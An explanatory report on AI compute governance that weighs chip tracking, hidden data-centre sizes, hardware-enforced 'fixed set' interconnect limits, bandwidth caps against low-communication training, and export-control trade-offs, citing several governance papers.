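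The number of accelerators a 10-megawatt site can run also depends on what the calculation includes. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 on each chip's rated power, 10 megawatts supports about 5,700 H100s. In GB200 racks, the same power would run roughly 14,000 H100-equivalents, before counting the building's cooling. A site small enough to escape satellite detection can therefore hold more computing power with each generation of accelerators.

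All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide. If the operator does try, Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though the upper end would be difficult. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million are traceable to a company, 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that many of these have identifiable owners, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is the most that could be hidden, and the actual number may be lower.

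Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that governments should track chips rather than rely on finding buildings. In their example, a state divides a training run on 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, with each site drawing about 6 megawatts. Even if this made the run 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford it. Data centres are also a poor target because, by their figures, more than 80% of data-centre power went to uses other than AI.

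### Accelerators that link only to fixed partners

Another proposal would change the accelerators so that a buyer can't combine them freely. Researchers at the RAND Corporation called this a "fixed set" in 2024. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, who include the RAND paper's first author, describe how it would work:

1. The manufacturer groups accelerators into a pod and gives each one a list of its permitted partners.
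2. A root of trust, a protected part of the hardware that the owner's software can't override, checks the partners and the firmware.
3. The accelerators exchange data at full speed inside the pod and at a very low speed with anything outside it.
4. An accelerator that detects altered firmware or an extra chip stops working.

In a more flexible version, the "adjustable cap", a regulator sets how many other accelerators each one may connect to, and each accelerator checks the cryptographic identity of any other it connects to. Encrypting the links would enforce either version, because an accelerator without the key could not read the data. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt its PCIe traffic, but the NVLink ports would probably need their own encryption hardware. Proving remotely which chips belong to the same cluster is still unsolved, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*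 (2024).

Fixed sets would prevent buyers from combining modules from different sources into a normal server. Today, a buyer can put eight H100 modules from eight sellers on a baseboard, and the server will work normally. If each module belonged to a different set, the NVLink connections would not start, and the modules would be little better than eight separate accelerators. But most smuggled accelerators arrive in complete servers, and the eight in a server would normally be a valid set, so the buyer would lose only the fast connections between servers.

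Fixed sets would make repairs harder for the buyer. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether the manufacturer could securely update the list of partners when a part breaks. A covert owner couldn't request an update as a lawful owner would. If 0.8–3.3% of accelerators need replacing each year, 6–24% of eight-module sets would lose a module in that time. Repairing the original module would avoid the problem, so fixed sets would make China's repair trade more valuable.

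### What low-communication training does to fixed sets

The limit on traffic between sets has to be far lower than might seem necessary. Scher and Thiergart calculated a limit for pods of 128 H100s training Llama 3.1 405B. Each pod processes a batch in 6.2 seconds and must then send about 812 gigabytes of gradients. Scher and Thiergart assumed that low-communication methods could make these messages 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Running a finished model needs very little bandwidth, because only text goes in and out.

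| What a pod of 128 H100s is doing | Bandwidth needed in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data-parallel training with other pods | 131 GB/s |
| Low-communication training with other pods | 13.1 MB/s |
| Running a finished model for users | 0.085 MB/s |
| Proposed limit (1 megabit a second) | 0.125 MB/s |

The proposed limit would make low-communication training about 100 times too slow. An ordinary gigabit cable would be enough, since it can carry data about ten times as fast as this kind of training needs.

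The factor of 100 shrinks if the pods train independently for longer. With 500 steps between exchanges instead of 100, the run would be about 21 times too slow. Keeping the accelerators fully busy would take about 10,500 steps between exchanges, far more than the few hundred in published experiments. Splitting the model between pods as a pipeline would not help much. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pipeline would process 1,250 tokens a second even with strong compression, about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

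A limit this strict therefore seems to survive current methods, but loading Llama's parameters into a pod at 1 megabit a second would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical switch that permits fast transfers occasionally, such as once every 48 hours, with cameras and inspectors to watch it. They also accept that pods producing images or video might need separate oversight.

This makes the method useful at declared sites but nearly useless against hidden ones, which have no inspectors. Only a limit built into the accelerator would still apply in a hidden cluster, but a strict one would make loading a model so slow that few lawful customers would buy the accelerator. Accelerators with a looser limit would be easier to sell but could still be used for low-communication training.

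Pods can also do a lot of training on their own. At 40% of rated speed, 128 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven and a half months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above that total. It would also prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would need five years to reach the same total.

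The number of accelerators allowed in a fixed set would have to fall as accelerators improve. Eight H100s have enough memory to train a model of about 53 billion parameters, at 12 bytes per parameter and ignoring activations. A Vera Rubin rack of 72 accelerators has enough for 1.7 trillion. Its maker could call the whole rack one fixed set, and the restriction would then do very little.

Before the first DiLoCo paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed monitoring data-centre chips, partly because their fast links distinguish them from other chips, and warned that regulators might need a different approach if training over slow links became practical. O'Gara and colleagues add that an owner might have to tamper with only a few devices to pass averaged gradients from one set of accelerators to another, so limits on communication between sets would be only as secure as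 the least secure accelerators.

### Networks in plans for international agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight plans, five of which include limits on bandwidth or delay. Their tables have no category for tracking switches, transceivers or baseboards. Only two of the plans include measures to detect illegal chip trading, and only two use financial intelligence. Investigators would probably need financial intelligence to connect one buyer's scattered orders.

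The plans rely on network controls to different degrees. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests letting pairs of chips communicate only with a governor's explicit permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to help modestly in the near term and then lose their effect as distributed training improves, so it recommends them only alongside direct limits on total computing. Scher and Thiergart want to monitor the supply of interconnect equipment, but their purpose is to check that the slow cables at declared sites are genuine.

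Scher and colleagues' draft agreement depends mainly on accounting for accelerators. Governments would locate existing ones through mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power monitoring and intelligence, and would track new ones from the factory. Switch orders could add to that evidence, but the 16-accelerator limit would apply whatever network the owner had. This is sensible because there are many ways to build a network, but it also means that a shortage of any other part would help the plan little.

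### Lost sales, Chinese substitutes and hardware already sold

Restrictions on links have a poor record. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the 2022 American limit on chip-to-chip bandwidth put too much weight on interconnect speed and that manufacturers could easily get around it, for instance by selling chips with adjustable speeds. Locking the speed in hardware would close that loophole but burden lawful customers. They enlarge their clusters, move servers between them and resell old ones, and a fixed set of chips makes all of this harder. O'Gara and colleagues warn that limits built into switches could also affect users who have nothing to do with AI training.

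Supporters answer that a restricted accelerator could be easier to export. The RAND paper's subtitle describes solutions for exempting chips from 3A090 and 4A090. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* would let exporters send more chips to less trusted countries if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. Whether sellers gain overall depends on how often regulators would otherwise have blocked those sales.

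Chinese customers can turn to Huawei, an alternative that most other buyers lack. The H200, which the United States now licenses for sale to China, is generally thought to be ahead of Huawei's accelerators in software and in networking for large clusters, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Fixed sets would remove the networking advantage and make Huawei's equipment more attractive. Every customer who switched would also drop off an American register. But Huawei's output depends on how many accelerators it can get made, so customers could not all switch at once. A small covert group outside China might not be able to switch at all.

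The largest gap is the hardware already in use. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding secure processors to existing servers would take one to three years, and that replacing the stock with better-protected chips would take two to five. A covert owner would not hand over servers for the upgrade, so the hundreds of thousands of accelerators that have probably reached China illicitly would keep their unrestricted links until they wore out. They would also become more useful if training methods keep improving roughly threefold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later.

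Registers can cover some of these older machines because manufacturers already have serial numbers and warranty records for the servers they have sold. They could match these records to the first buyers without waiting for a new generation of chips.
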